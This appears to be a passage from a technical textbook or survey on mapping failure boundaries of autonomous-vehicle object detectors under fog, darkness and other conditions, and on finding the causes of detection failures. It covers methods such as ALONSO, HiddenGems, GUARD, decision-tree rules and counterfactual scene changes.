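A search for failures produces a list of scenes in which the detector fails, but a tester may also need to know how much fog or darkness the detector can tolerate before it stops meeting its requirement. Let f(w) be the detector's score on a fixed set of scenes under conditions w, such as an amount of fog and an amount of darkness, and let t be the lowest acceptable score. The detector passes where f(w) ≥ t and fails where f(w) < t, and the failure boundary separates these two sets of conditions. The boundary depends on the detector, the scenes and t.

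Neither the average score nor the worst scene gives the position of the boundary. Suppose two detectors have these F1 scores as fog increases from none (0) to the maximum (1), and the requirement is 0.65:

| Fog | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Detector B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

B has the better average and the better worst score. But if the scores change linearly between the measured levels, B falls below the requirement at a fog level of about 0.13, while A passes up to 0.54.

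Robustness benchmarks commonly report averages, which don't show how severe a condition must be before a model fails. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) proposes averaging a classifier's accuracy over 15 kinds of image damage at five strengths each. Comparing only clear and bad weather gives even less information. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a study of drone detection, average precision fell by 0.545 in total as fog thickened. The lightest fog caused 0.194 of that drop, and the score barely changed once the fog was thick. A tester who had measured only clear air and the thickest fog, then drawn a straight line between them, would have placed the boundary in much thicker fog than the detector could handle.

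### One condition at a time

The simplest boundary is the lowest intensity of one condition at which detection fails. Pettersen and Zhu (2026) measured it in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* by editing 100 photographs, 60 from dashcams and 40 from a general collection. They increased fog, darkness or another effect in steps of 2.5 percent until the detector's output no longer matched its output on the original photograph, because either the class had changed or the boxes overlapped too little. They averaged this first-failure intensity over the photographs. The table gives some of the averages, as percentages of the maximum intensity.

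| Detector | Fog | Darkness | Excess brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 59 | 88.5 | 24 |
| YOLOv11s | 61.1 | 90.5 | 25 |
| Faster R-CNN | 70 | 98.8 | No failure |

Pettersen and Zhu conclude that Faster R-CNN can be expected to fail in fog above 70 percent. This figure is the average intensity at which the detector failed, so it failed on some photographs in lighter fog. The failure points varied widely between photographs, with standard deviations of 25 percentage points for one detector in fog and over 30 in two other cases. A safe limit would be the intensity up to which the detector still works on nearly all photographs, and 100 photographs are too few to estimate it well.

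The measure is also lenient because it follows only the best-detected object in each photograph. A distant pedestrian could disappear in light fog without affecting the result, as long as the detector still found the nearest car. The measure also uses the detector's own output on the original photograph as its baseline, so an object the detector overlooked there never counts as a miss.

Testing all 40 steps is slow. A binary search, which tests the middle of the remaining range and discards half, would need about six tests. But it works only if a detector that fails at one intensity also fails at every higher one, and Pettersen and Zhu do not know whether this holds. With snow, every detector's average confidence dropped sharply at the first step and then gradually recovered. They attribute this to the editing software, so the low first-failure intensities for snow (19 percent for YOLOv5s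 and 15 percent for YOLOv11s) may not reflect performance in real snow. The percentages also have no physical units yet, so someone would have to convert the fog limit into a visibility range in metres before a vehicle could use it.

### Why separate limits do not give the limit for both

Separate limits for fog and darkness do not show which combinations of the two are acceptable. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a detector needs a pedestrian's contrast to be at least 8 times the noise, and that the ratio in clear daylight is 20. If fog and dim light each halve the ratio, either one alone leaves it at 10, and the detector still finds the pedestrian. Together they reduce it to 5, and the detector misses the pedestrian.

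Li and colleagues give a measured example from KITTI, a collection of photographs from German roads. In one frame with four vehicles, the detector YOLO11s met an F1 requirement of 0.65 with fog alone at 0.25 of its maximum and with low light alone at 0.25. With both at 0.25, it found only one of the four vehicles, and F1 fell to 2/5 = 0.4. If a vehicle's makers allowed any fog up to the fog limit and any darkness up to the darkness limit, they would permit this combination. Tests that apply one effect at a time cannot reveal the problem. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding people in aerial rescue images, acknowledges this limitation and notes that a real flood at night combines several effects.

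### How ALONSO maps combinations

Li and colleagues developed a method called ALONSO to find the boundary for combinations of conditions without testing them all. They used all 7,481 labelled KITTI training photographs. KITTI contains only good-weather scenes, according to *Optimal Sensor Data Fusion Architecture for Object Detection in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2018), so they edited the images to add bad weather.

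The fog edit uses the estimated distance to each part of the photographed scene. At fog intensity s, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera directly from d metres away is exp(−0.06 × s × d). With s = 0.5, this share is 55 percent at 20 m and 22 percent at 50 m. With s = 1, it is 5 percent at 50 m, so the meteorological visibility is about 50 m.

Fog, low light and rain each have nine levels from 0 to 1, which gives 729 combinations. One test, or query, gives the pooled F1 score for all the photographs at one combination. Testing every combination takes about 5.5 million images per detector. The researchers did this to have a reference for checking ALONSO, but a later user would not need to.

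ALONSO starts with 11 settings: the centre of the grid, its eight corners and two random points. It then fits a Gaussian process to the scores. Before any tests, the model assumes a correlation of 0.87 between scores one level apart on a single factor and 0.58 between scores two levels apart. From the model's prediction and uncertainty for each untested setting, ALONSO calculates the probability p that the detector passes. The next test follows from these probabilities:

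```
U         = sum of p × (1 − p) over all untested settings
next test = the setting expected to reduce U the most
```

The term p × (1 − p) is 0.25 for a setting that is equally likely to pass or fail, and about 0.01 for one with a 99 percent chance of passing, so U is large when many settings have uncertain outcomes. This rule, known as stepwise uncertainty reduction, comes from *Sequential design of computer experiments for the estimation of a probability of failure* (Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues, 2010), which used it to estimate how often an industrial system fails. To save computation, ALONSO compares at most 16 candidates: the eight settings whose predicted scores are closest to 0.65 relative to their uncertainty, and the eight with the greatest uncertainty.

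After each test, ALONSO counts the untested settings for which the model's 90 percent interval includes 0.65, meaning the score could still plausibly fall on either side of that value. It stops when this count is at most 10 percent of the grid (72 of 729 settings) after three tests in a row.

### The eighth query on the fog and low-light grid

A smaller grid with only fog and low light has 81 settings, and ALONSO starts with seven tests instead of 11. Li and colleagues show how it chose the eighth and fifteenth for YOLO11s:

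| | Query 8 | Query 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Fog, low light | 0.5, 0.875 | 0.375, 0.875 |
| Predicted F1 | 0.658 | 0.673 |
| Standard deviation | 0.078 | 0.025 |
| Probability of passing | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Expected reduction in U at this setting | 0.248 | 0.146 |
| Expected reduction in U at all others | 1.278 | 0.259 |
| Measured F1 | 0.643 | 0.668 |

For query 8, the predicted score is 0.008 above the requirement, or 0.108 standard deviations, which gives a 54 percent chance of passing. Testing the setting removes its own uncertainty of 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.248. Most of the benefit comes from the other 73 untested settings, because their scores are correlated with this one. The setting with the same fog but slightly less darkness (0.75) alone contributes 0.148. The total benefit is 1.526, just ahead of 1.499 for the next best candidate. The measured score was 0.643, so the detector failed even though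 its predicted chance of passing was slightly above half.

By query 15, the model's uncertainty was much lower. The runner-up setting was itself more uncertain (0.190), but testing it would have reduced uncertainty less at other settings (0.185), so ALONSO chose a setting that was already fairly likely to pass. It passed with a score of 0.668. Linear interpolation between the two measured scores puts the boundary, a score of 0.65, at fog 0.465 for this level of darkness.

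### How many tests the boundary takes

Li and colleagues ran this procedure on 19 three-factor grids that contained both passing and failing settings, with ten different starts for each. Some grids included falling snow or snow on the ground. They considered a boundary accurate if it misclassified at most 5 percent of the failing settings and at most 5 percent of the passing ones. Each run could use at most 128 tests, and runs that never met the stopping rule count as 128 in the averages.

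| Choice of tests | Average number of tests | Runs that stopped, of 190 | Stopped with an accurate boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALONSO | 69.3 | 190 | 188 |
| Grid, coarse to fine | 106.0 | 165 | 160 |
| Random | 111.7 | 107 | 44 |

The 69.3 tests are less than a tenth of the 729 settings. With fewer factors, ALONSO needed a larger share of the possible tests before its boundary became accurate and stayed accurate. It needed about 18 of 81 with two factors and between five and six of nine with one.

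The researchers also checked the boundaries at settings between the grid points, after giving each method the same number of tests. Out of 9,120 decisions, ALONSO got 23 wrong, the grid 87 and random choice 132. Even random choice was wrong only 1.4 percent of the time, partly because all three methods used the same Gaussian process to estimate results at untested settings. When the researchers instead gave each untested grid setting the result of its nearest tested neighbour, random choice was wrong for 8.8 percent of those settings, compared with 3.3 percent with the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process works well here because a score pooled over thousands of photographs changes smoothly with the weather.

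The two runs that stopped with an inaccurate boundary both involved Faster R-CNN and very small failure regions. In one run, the detector failed at six settings and ALONSO labeled one of them as passing. In the other, ALONSO mislabeled one of 13 failures. Because the stopping rule allows 72 undecided settings, ALONSO can easily miss a region of six. A tester worried about a rare but dangerous combination could keep testing until no undecided settings remain near the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

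### Each detector has its own boundary

The detector that scores best in clear weather is not always the best choice in bad weather. The last column below shows how many of the 4,201 combinations of fog, low light, rain and the two kinds of snow each detector passed.

| Detector | F1 in clear images | F1 at fog 0.5, low light 1.0 | Settings passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
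| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

In the table, YOLO11s is the only detector that fails at fog 0.5 and low light 1.0, although it has the highest score in clear images. It missed the requirement by only 0.007. Such reversals are uncommon. Faster R-CNN passed where YOLO11s failed at 28 settings, and the opposite happened at 769.

When Li and colleagues reused one detector's boundary for another, 34.5 percent of the pass-or-fail decisions were wrong, compared with 0.95 percent when they used the detector's own boundary. Much of the error arises because some detectors score lower in nearly all conditions. Assuming that all three detectors respond to weather in the same way, but at different overall levels, reduced the error rate to 12.3 percent for the same number of tests. With three times as many tests the rate was still 5.2 percent, so the detectors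 also differ in how they respond to particular mixtures of weather. A manufacturer that replaces or retrains a detector therefore has to measure the boundary again.

### From thousands of photographs to a single view

A boundary for 7,481 photographs describes average performance over many streets, but driving requires predicting whether the detector will work on the street ahead. Li and colleagues tried to predict a separate boundary for each of 6,676 frames from 40 drives. They used a neural network to estimate the F1 score at all 729 settings from a clear image of the frame, then combined this estimate with measured scores from similar-looking frames on the same drive.

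Without any tests on the new frame, the method predicted the result correctly for 77.8 percent of the settings checked. Predicting from the average response of the whole drive was correct for 66.0 percent. Four tests on the frame itself, one in clear conditions and three in mixed weather, raised the method's accuracy from 77.8 to 82.0 percent. It still predicted a pass for 16 percent of the settings at which the detector failed.

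These results depend on having tested nearby frames. When the researchers withheld random frames, copying the scores of the most similar-looking frame led to wrong decisions 24 percent of the time. When they withheld a continuous stretch of a drive, the error rate rose to 39 percent, slightly worse than using the drive's average. They did not test the method on new routes or in natural weather, where the realism of the edited images would also matter.

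Boundaries for single frames are unstable because one vehicle can change the result. In the frame with four vehicles, the detector failed with fog and low light both at 0.25. In the next frame, it found two of the four, which gave an F1 of 4/6, or 0.67, and it passed. It passed because it had detected a vehicle farther away, though it still missed the nearest parked one.

### How the requirement moves the boundary

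That frame also shows that a detector can meet the F1 requirement of 0.65 while missing half of the vehicles. Li and colleagues chose 0.65 because it was the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three detectors reached on the clear photographs. They did not derive it from stopping distances or any other measure of danger. The tests covered only cars, vans and trucks at least 25 pixels tall, so the boundaries do not apply to pedestrians or to vehicles that appear smaller in the image.

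Small changes to the requirement can move the boundary noticeably. With fog, low light and rain all at 1/3, ALONSO predicted an F1 of 0.687 for YOLO11s, and the nearest point on the boundary was 0.16 away on the intensity scale. Over that distance, the predicted score falls by 0.037 to the required 0.65. If the score falls evenly, raising the requirement by 0.01 brings the boundary about 0.04 closer, or a third of a grid step. Raising the requirement to 0.70 would make RT-DETR-L fail even in clear weather.

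### HiddenGems and GUARD

Earlier methods mapped boundaries for the driving of a whole vehicle or its planner. *HiddenGems* (Petrov and colleagues, 2022) simulated a pedestrian crossing illegally in front of an autonomous vehicle. It mapped the conditions under which the vehicle avoided a collision, stayed in its lane and kept within acceleration limits, using a sixth as many simulations as a full grid. In Li and colleagues' comparison, HiddenGems performed nearly as well as ALONSO, averaging 78 tests and finding an accurate boundary in 181 of 190 runs.

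*Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) describes GUARD, which adds a third category, "unknown", for scenes that the model cannot classify with enough confidence. At the paper's 70 percent confidence level, the setting for ALONSO's eighth query would have been unknown, because its chance of passing was 54 percent. GUARD picks the scene with the highest value of 0.5σ − |μ − t|, which favours uncertain scenes with predicted scores close to the requirement. Unlike ALONSO's rule, this does not account for how much testing a scene would help classify other scenes.

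Tu and colleagues tested a motion planner in ten traffic scenarios with five parameters each, and required it to stay at least 1 m from other road users. The table shows the results after 1,000 simulations per scenario.

| Method | Share of failing conditions identified | Share of predicted passes that were failures |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD | 59% | 5.9% |
| Grid | 25% | 18.9% |
| HiddenGems | 15% | 16.0% |

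HiddenGems did much worse with five parameters than with three weather factors. It divides the space into cells, and Tu and colleagues could use only six levels of each parameter, which still gives 7,776 cells. GUARD does not divide the space into cells, but it left 41 percent of the failing conditions unidentified.

Tu and colleagues also replaced GUARD's rule with the lower confidence bound described earlier, which searches for the worst scene. It did almost as well, identifying 52 percent of the failing conditions, with 6.0 percent of predicted passes wrong. They suspect it did well because the planner failed only in small regions, where even the worst scenes lie near the boundary. For a detector like RT-DETR-L, which failed at 88 percent of the weather settings, a search for the worst score could run most of its tests far from the boundary.

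## Grouping failures by cause

A boundary map works for the few conditions that the tester has already picked. After a broad search, the tester may have several hundred failing scenes, each with twenty or more recorded parameters, and no idea which parameters matter. An engineer needs a short rule, such as "misses pedestrians beyond 60 m after dusk". Finding a rule that fits the failures is fairly easy, but showing that distance and darkness cause them takes further tests.

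### How decision trees and anchors produce rules

A decision tree divides the scenes with a series of yes-or-no questions about their parameters. At each step, the algorithm tries every parameter and every cut-off, and keeps the question that best separates passes from failures. The Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of scenes in the group that fail. It is 0 if all the scenes have the same result and 0.5 if half of them fail.

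Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 30 of 100 scenes, which gives an impurity of 0.42. It misses the pedestrian in 24 of the 40 scenes where the pedestrian is beyond 60 m, and in six of the other 60. These two groups have impurities of 0.48 and 0.18, with a weighted average of 0.30. If no other split gives a lower average, the tree splits the scenes at 60 m first. It then splits the 40 distant scenes by the height of the sun. The detector misses the pedestrian in 18 of the 20 distant scenes with the sun below the horizon, and this path gives the rule "beyond 60 m and sun below the horizon".

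The rule's precision is the share of matching scenes in which the detector fails, here 18/20 or 90 percent. Its recall is the share of all failures that match it, here 18/30 or 60 percent. A rule that describes a single failing scene in great detail can have perfect precision but very low recall.

An anchor is a rule built around a single scene. Starting from a failing scene, the algorithm looks for a few conditions that keep the result at "fail" while everything else varies at random. Because this requires results for many altered scenes, Kim and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict pass or fail from the scene parameters instead of rendering each scene. They then ran the anchor algorithm on these predictions.

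### Failure rules from Grand Theft Auto V

Kim and colleagues applied both methods to four Scenic programs. Each program fixed the camera at one place in the game and varied the traffic, weather and time of day. They rendered 950 images per program to extract rules and another 950 to test them, and counted the detector's output for an image as correct if its F1 score exceeded 0.8. They added the failure rules to the programs as constraints and rendered 500 new images from each refined program. The table shows the rule that produced the most failures for each program.

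| Situation | Best failure rule | Incorrect images, original program | Incorrect images, refined program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a traffic island | Map x coordinate at most −200.76, distance at most 8.84 m, model "Pranger" | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car partly hiding another | After 7:30, any weather except "Neutral", first car nearer than 11.3 m | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merging, sunrise ahead | Before 8:00, "Neutral" weather, first car's heading at most 218°, little red in the third car's colour | 38.3% | 83.4% |
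| Car cutting in, three others nearby | Three specific car models and three colour ranges | 10.4% | 57.3% |

Testing the rules on new images is the best part of this study, because an algorithm that tries thousands of rules will find some that fit the old images by luck. For the car cutting in, one of the decision-tree rules led to failures in only 9.9 percent of new images, slightly fewer than with no rule. Anchors produced the best failure rule in three of the four situations. The researchers also tried sorting the images by which neurons were active inside the detector before extracting rules. This tended to improve the rules for images the detector got right and worsen the rules for those it got wrong.

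The rule has high precision but low recall. The game offers 14 car models and Scenic picks among them uniformly by default, so at most one traffic-island scene in 14 contains a Pranger, a park ranger's SUV. Even though the detector fails in 87.2 percent of those scenes, the rule covers at most 18 percent of all failures in traffic-island scenes and leaves the rest unexplained.

The last rule in the table is even narrower. If models and colours were drawn uniformly, only about one scene in 180,000 would satisfy it, so it must describe scenes similar to a single failing image. The detector failed on 57.3 percent of the new images, so at least part of the rule matters, but the test doesn't show whether that part is the models, the colours, or just a single model or colour.

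The failure rule for the partly hidden car has conditions on time and weather that also appear in the best rule for correct images in the same situation, so those conditions can't explain why the detector fails on some images and not others. The two rules differ in the distance to the first car, and the rule for correct images also limits that car to eight of the 14 models. The detector is still correct on more than half of the images that satisfy the failure rule.

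### Why nearby cars failed more often

On the traffic island, the best rule for finding correct images was an x coordinate of at least −198.1. Selecting images by this rule raised the share of correct ones from 65.3 to 89.4 percent. The camera stood at −209.1, so the car had to be at least 11 m away along that axis, which Kim and colleagues treat as equivalent to a distance of more than 11 m. The failure rule also includes an x coordinate, which limits the car to within 8.3 m of the camera along the axis and adds almost nothing to the rule's distance limit of 8.84 m. The detector therefore did worse on near cars than on far ones, which the researchers call counter-intuitive.

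The program placed every car between 5 and 20 m from the camera, and a car at 20 m is still large in the image. The rule therefore applies only to differences between very close and fairly close cars. It is consistent with the evidence that distant objects are harder to detect, because the test had no scenes at long range, such as 60 m.

The failures may not be misses either, because an image counts as incorrect even if the detector only draws a duplicate box around the scene's only car. The detector could plausibly draw two boxes, or one badly fitting box, around a large SUV that fills much of the image and is turned up to 90 degrees from the camera's direction. Kim and colleagues do not report how many of the incorrect images contained an undetected car.

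The map coordinate could also stand for something other than distance. With a fixed camera, moving the car changes its distance, the background and the shadows that fall on it, all at once. All four programs fixed the camera's position and heading, so a tester can't separate these explanations using their images. A tester could separate them by moving the camera and the car together to several other places while keeping them 8 m apart. If the detector still fails, the short distance is a likely cause. If it fails only at this traffic island, the surroundings matter.

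### When the cause is not a simulator parameter

A decision tree can use only the values in its table. GTA V did not supply the distance between the cars, so Kim and colleagues calculated it and added it to the table. In the situation with the partly hidden car, the game placed pedestrians close to the camera, although the program contained none, and the detector often labelled them as cars. The table had no column for these pedestrians, so no rule could include them. The researchers suspect that this is why anchors did worse than decision trees in that situation.

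If a detector misses pedestrians in the shadow of a bridge and the simulator doesn't record who is in shadow, a decision tree might describe the misses by the bridge's map coordinates and a range of hours. Someone who looks at that location may guess that the shadow is the cause, but a rule based on coordinates can't predict a miss under another bridge.

Clustering groups failures by similarities in the images instead of the parameters. In the version that performed best in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023), a pretrained network converts each failing image into a list of numbers that describe its visual features. A second algorithm compresses the lists, and a third groups images whose compressed lists are similar. An engineer then looks at a few images from each cluster and names what they share.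 In the bridge example, the tester would hope to see a cluster of images showing pedestrians in a dark strip of road.

Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 such procedures on six tasks, including estimating where a driver is looking and finding a child left in a car. They created failures with known causes, such as poor lighting or a wrongly set camera, so that they could check the results. With the best procedures, an average of 94.3 percent of the images in a cluster had the same cause, and the clusters covered 96.7 percent of the causes. The tasks did not include pedestrian detection, and deliberately created causes may be easier to tell apart than natural ones.

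Clusters of failures also lack a comparison with successes. If half of the failing images show wet roads, the tester might blame the rain, but half of the successful images may show wet roads too. The tester can easily check this by looking at a random sample of successful images from similar places.

Another approach starts with a list of attributes that safety experts consider important. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, used attributes such as age, clothing colour and occlusion. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labelled each pedestrian in a set of photographs. A search program called SliceLine then went through all single attributes and pairs of attributes, and ranked the resulting groups by this score:

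```
score = 0.95 × (group miss rate − overall miss rate) / overall miss rate
      − 0.05 × (all pedestrians − pedestrians in group) / pedestrians in group
```

The detector Faster R-CNN missed about 5.7 percent of the pedestrians in BDD100k, a collection of American street scenes. The worst of the five top-ranked groups contained 14.2 percent of the pedestrians, and the detector missed an estimated 22.1 percent of those. That group scores about 2.4, while a group with the same miss rate but only 1 percent of the pedestrians would score −2.2, because the second term lowers the scores of small groups. The search therefore favours common weaknesses and can pass over a rare one that is just as severe.

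CLIP also makes mistakes. When the researchers checked 60 pedestrians from German street scenes whom CLIP had labelled as wearing dark clothes, they estimated that only about 65 percent of such labels were right. Wrong labels mix the groups and make their miss rates look more alike. Suppose 70 percent of the "dark coat" labels and 90 percent of the "light coat" labels are right, and the measured miss rates are 20 and 8 percent. The true rate for dark coats is then:

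```
(0.20 × 0.90 − 0.08 × 0.30) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.26
```

This correction assumes that the detector's errors don't depend on CLIP's. It can go wrong when an image is difficult for both, as a blurry pedestrian may be. In a trial on celebrity portraits with known attributes, the tested classifier's true error rate for women in hats was 69 percent, and the correction raised the estimate from 38 to 61 percent. For beardless people in hats, the correction overshot, raising the estimate from 33 to 69 percent when the true rate was 51 percent.

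Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues removed small pedestrians before the search, partly because size would otherwise have dominated the results. Among the remaining pedestrians, the groups on which the two models tested on street scenes were weak often involved occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour. One dataset contains many night scenes and the other many grey ones, but the list of attributes didn't include time of day or brightness, so dark clothing may partly be a proxy for dark surroundings. Similarly, if a model missed a pedestrian in the shadow of a bridge, the search might attribute the miss to their clothes.

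Methods without a fixed list of causes can find ones that nobody thought of, but their groups may be hard to interpret. In the portrait trial, the top group from a method called DOMINO contained 64 percent of all errors, making it too broad to suggest a remedy. The top group from another method, Spotlight, had an error rate of 92 percent but no description.

In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) automate the description of clusters of hard images. They divide images into easy and hard ones according to the model's confidence, cluster each set separately, and compare every hard cluster with the most similar easy one. They then choose three sentences that fit the hard cluster from a prepared list, which includes sentences such as "An image taken at night". They prefer sentences that do not fit the easy cluster equally well.

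The method was tested on models that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene instead of drawing boxes. On two of three datasets, the comparison with easy clusters correctly identified night and dusk as causes of failure. On the third, it identified fog, which did not reduce performance enough to count as a weakness, and missed night, which did. The closest easy clusters also contained night images, so night did not stand out in the comparison. A simpler version without the comparison found night, but also named fog, rain and snow as causes. The sentence list includes tunnels, so the method might describe the bridge's shadow as a tunnel. It always returns three sentences, even if none of them fits.

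### Distance mistaken for darkness

Even if the table contains the right parameter, a comparison can point to the wrong one. In this invented test of 1,000 scenes, the detector seems to have a problem with darkness:

| | Pedestrian within 30 m | Pedestrian beyond 60 m | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 20 misses in 400 (5%) | 40 misses in 100 (40%) | 60 misses in 500 (12%) |
| Night | 5 misses in 100 (5%) | 160 misses in 400 (40%) | 165 misses in 500 (33%) |

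The last column shows nearly three times as many misses at night as by day, but at either distance the miss rate is the same. The difference arises only because 80 percent of the night scenes contain a distant pedestrian, compared with 20 percent of the day scenes. Distance is therefore a confounder, meaning that it affects the miss rate and also differs between the day and night scenes. With the daytime mix of distances, the night-time miss rate would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12 percent, the same as by day.

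In these data, the words "at night" add nothing to the rule "misses pedestrians beyond 60 m at night", so improving the headlights would not help. The rule still looks good because it covers 160 of the 225 misses, and the miss rate in matching scenes is 40 percent, compared with 22.5 percent overall. "At night" would belong in the rule if the detector missed, say, 70 percent of distant pedestrians at night and 40 percent by day. To justify a rule with two conditions, the tester needs the results for all four combinations.

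A decision tree would handle this table correctly. It would split the scenes by distance first, and splitting them again by light would add nothing. If the table left out distance, the same algorithm would split the scenes by light, and darkness would wrongly appear to cause the misses.

Choosing distance and sun height independently at random avoids most of this problem, because day and night scenes then have similar mixes of distances. An active search can create it. Once the search has found misses of distant pedestrians in the dark, it renders more scenes like them, and soon most of the night scenes contain distant pedestrians. The tester may be left with only three or four scenes of a nearby pedestrian at night. No analysis can make up for having so few, but the simulator can render a few hundred more.

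With many parameters, a full table has too many cells to fill. The tester can instead compare individual pedestrians who are alike in everything recorded except the suspected cause. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) uses CARLA data that includes each pedestrian's distance, visible percentage, number of pixels and 3D model. If one pedestrian model has a low score, the tester can compare it with other models at the same distance and visibility. This can rule out recorded confounders but not unrecorded ones, such as the shadow of the bridge.

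### Changing one parameter of a failing scene

A simulator can also test a failure more directly by rendering the scene again with a single change. In a method described by Fremont and colleagues, the tester writes the failing scene as a Scenic program with fixed values, then lets some of them vary. The researchers used this method to trace one misclassified image to a gap in the detector's training images. Replacing some of those images to fill the gap improved the detector's performance on its original test set without enlarging the training set.

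Here are possible results for a scene in which a detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, 62 m away, with the sun 5° below the horizon:

| Single change | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance from 62 to 40 m | Found |
| Sun from −5° to 30° | Found |
| Dark coat to light coat | Missed |
| Car and pedestrian moved 200 m along the road | Missed |

Either of the first two changes prevents the miss, so the detector fails because of the combination of distance and darkness, as in the earlier example with the noisy image. The coat and the place don't seem to matter in this scene, but the tester should repeat the changes on many failing scenes before generalising.

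Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. If thick fog and a parked van are each enough to hide the pedestrian, the detector still misses the pedestrian when only one of them is removed, so neither appears to be a cause. The tester then has to remove both at once.

In *Causal BERT*, Resnick, Litany and colleagues automatically made single changes to 10,000 CARLA scenes. They wrote each scene as a sequence of symbols for the weather and for each vehicle's type, position and rotation. A language model trained to fill gaps in such sequences then replaced one element, such as a vehicle's type. Because the model had learned from ordinary scenes, it mostly chose plausible replacements. The researchers rendered the scene before and after the change, and counted the effect as large if the detector's score moved by at least 0.2 in the direction that made the listed item look difficult.

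| Item changed to or from | Number of changes | Share with a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Diamondback bicycle | 123 | 24.4% |
| Cloudy and dark weather | 36 | 19.4% |
| Cybertruck | 94 | 6.4% |
| Citroën C3 | 188 | 1.6% |

Resnick and colleagues checked the list by building test sets with more of each item. As expected, the detector did very badly on bicycles and well on the Citroën, but it did surprisingly well in cloudy, dark weather. The 19.4 percent figure is only seven of 36 changes, so chance may explain much of it. The researchers concluded that weather was not a conclusive factor.

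A change to one parameter can alter several things in the image. Replacing a car with a bicycle may reveal a vehicle that the car was hiding, so the score can change for reasons unrelated to bicycles. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge this. They left out all changes of position because those often moved the vehicle out of view and also changed the background.

Their score is also poorly suited to finding misses. It multiplies each predicted box's confidence by its IoU and averages the results over all predicted boxes. If one car scores 0.81 and another 0.30, the average is 0.56. If a change makes the detector miss the second car, only the first box remains and the average rises to 0.81, which the method would count as an improvement. For a search aimed at missed pedestrians, the tester should check whether each pedestrian was detected before and after the change.

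Researchers can also plan single-factor tests in advance. In *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving by Extraction of Object-Level Annotations*, Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila (2021) varied only a pedestrian's position and orientation in one CARLA test set, at depths of 10 to 35 m. In another, they placed each of CARLA's 26 pedestrian models in the same spot, and they repeated this set at night. They tested five networks that label pixels instead of drawing boxes. Each network was trained from a different random starting point, which helps to distinguish a general weakness from an accident of one training run. They found that pedestrian types that were rare in training did not necessarily have weak results, so rarity alone is not a safe explanation for a failure.

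### Child size, distance and fog in a 2026 study

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, varied one factor at a time, or a small combination, in CARLA. They connected the detector YOLOv5s, trained on everyday photographs, to an automatic brake, and recorded whether the car braked for a crossing pedestrian. A first set of 25 varied runs gave inconsistent results for both adults and children. The researchers then looked at separate factors:

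| Factor | Number of runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adult or child | Not reported | Children consistently missed, adults mostly detected |
| Long or short distance, crossing from left or right | 15 per combination and pedestrian type | Failures at short distance |
| Clothing brightness and contrast | 15 each for adults and children | Late braking for at least one brightly dressed adult, children unreliable |
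| 50 percent fog | 5 per pedestrian type | Children consistently missed, adults sometimes detected late |

Five runs are very few. A detector that missed children in only 55 percent of such runs would still miss them in all five about one time in 20. The fog result for children has a more basic problem. The detector already missed them consistently in the runs that compared children with adults, so fog couldn't make the result any worse. An effect of fog could show up only with adults, where the evidence is an occasional delay in five runs.

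The failures at short distance resemble Kim and colleagues' result, but may have a different explanation. Bennaceur and colleagues suspect a cluttered background. They also judged the system partly by its braking, so some failures may have occurred because the car had too little time to stop, even though the detector worked. To test the detector alone, they would need to report the distance at which it first detected the pedestrian.

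With a larger version of the detector, the car braked late at short range too, and the researchers blame the detector's longer processing time. But the larger version took only 1.6 milliseconds longer per image, and a car at 30 mph travels 2 cm in that time. That delay is unlikely to explain the late braking unless something else in the system amplified it.

Comparing adults with children does not fully isolate the effect of size, because child models can also differ in proportions, clothes and movement. Placing the child closer to the camera, so that child and adult have the same height in the image, would help separate the effect of size from these other differences.

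Bennaceur and colleagues also provide better evidence about the cause, because they trained YOLOv5s further on 1,000 examples of simulated children. In the scenarios that had failed, the collision rate fell from 100 percent to zero in normal weather, and successful braking in 50 percent fog rose from zero to 100 percent. The children were no larger in the image than before, so the images must already have contained enough information to detect them. Lack of suitable training therefore explains these misses better than small size alone. But the added training images also came from CARLA, so the detector may have needed training on CARLA's rendering as much as on children.

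## From failures found to a failure rate

An engineer can use a rule such as "misses pedestrians beyond 60 m after dusk" to improve a detector. To estimate how often the detector will miss someone in ordinary driving, the engineer must also know how often those conditions occur. The share of searched scenes in which the detector failed doesn't give the failure rate on the road, because that share depends on which scenes the search chose.

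Suppose a search renders 1,000 scenes with one pedestrian each. In 250 of them the pedestrian is far away in the dark, and the detector misses 60 percent of these pedestrians. It misses 4 percent in the other 750 scenes. That makes 150 + 30 = 180 misses, a miss rate of 18 percent in the search. If far, dark scenes make up only 2 percent of real encounters with a pedestrian, the real miss rate is 0.02 × 60 + 0.98 × 4 = 5.1 percent. If 500 of the 1,000 scenes had been far and dark, the miss rate in the search would have been 32 percent for the same detector.

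The 2 percent comes from the exposure distribution, which is how often each combination of conditions occurs in real driving.

### Importance sampling

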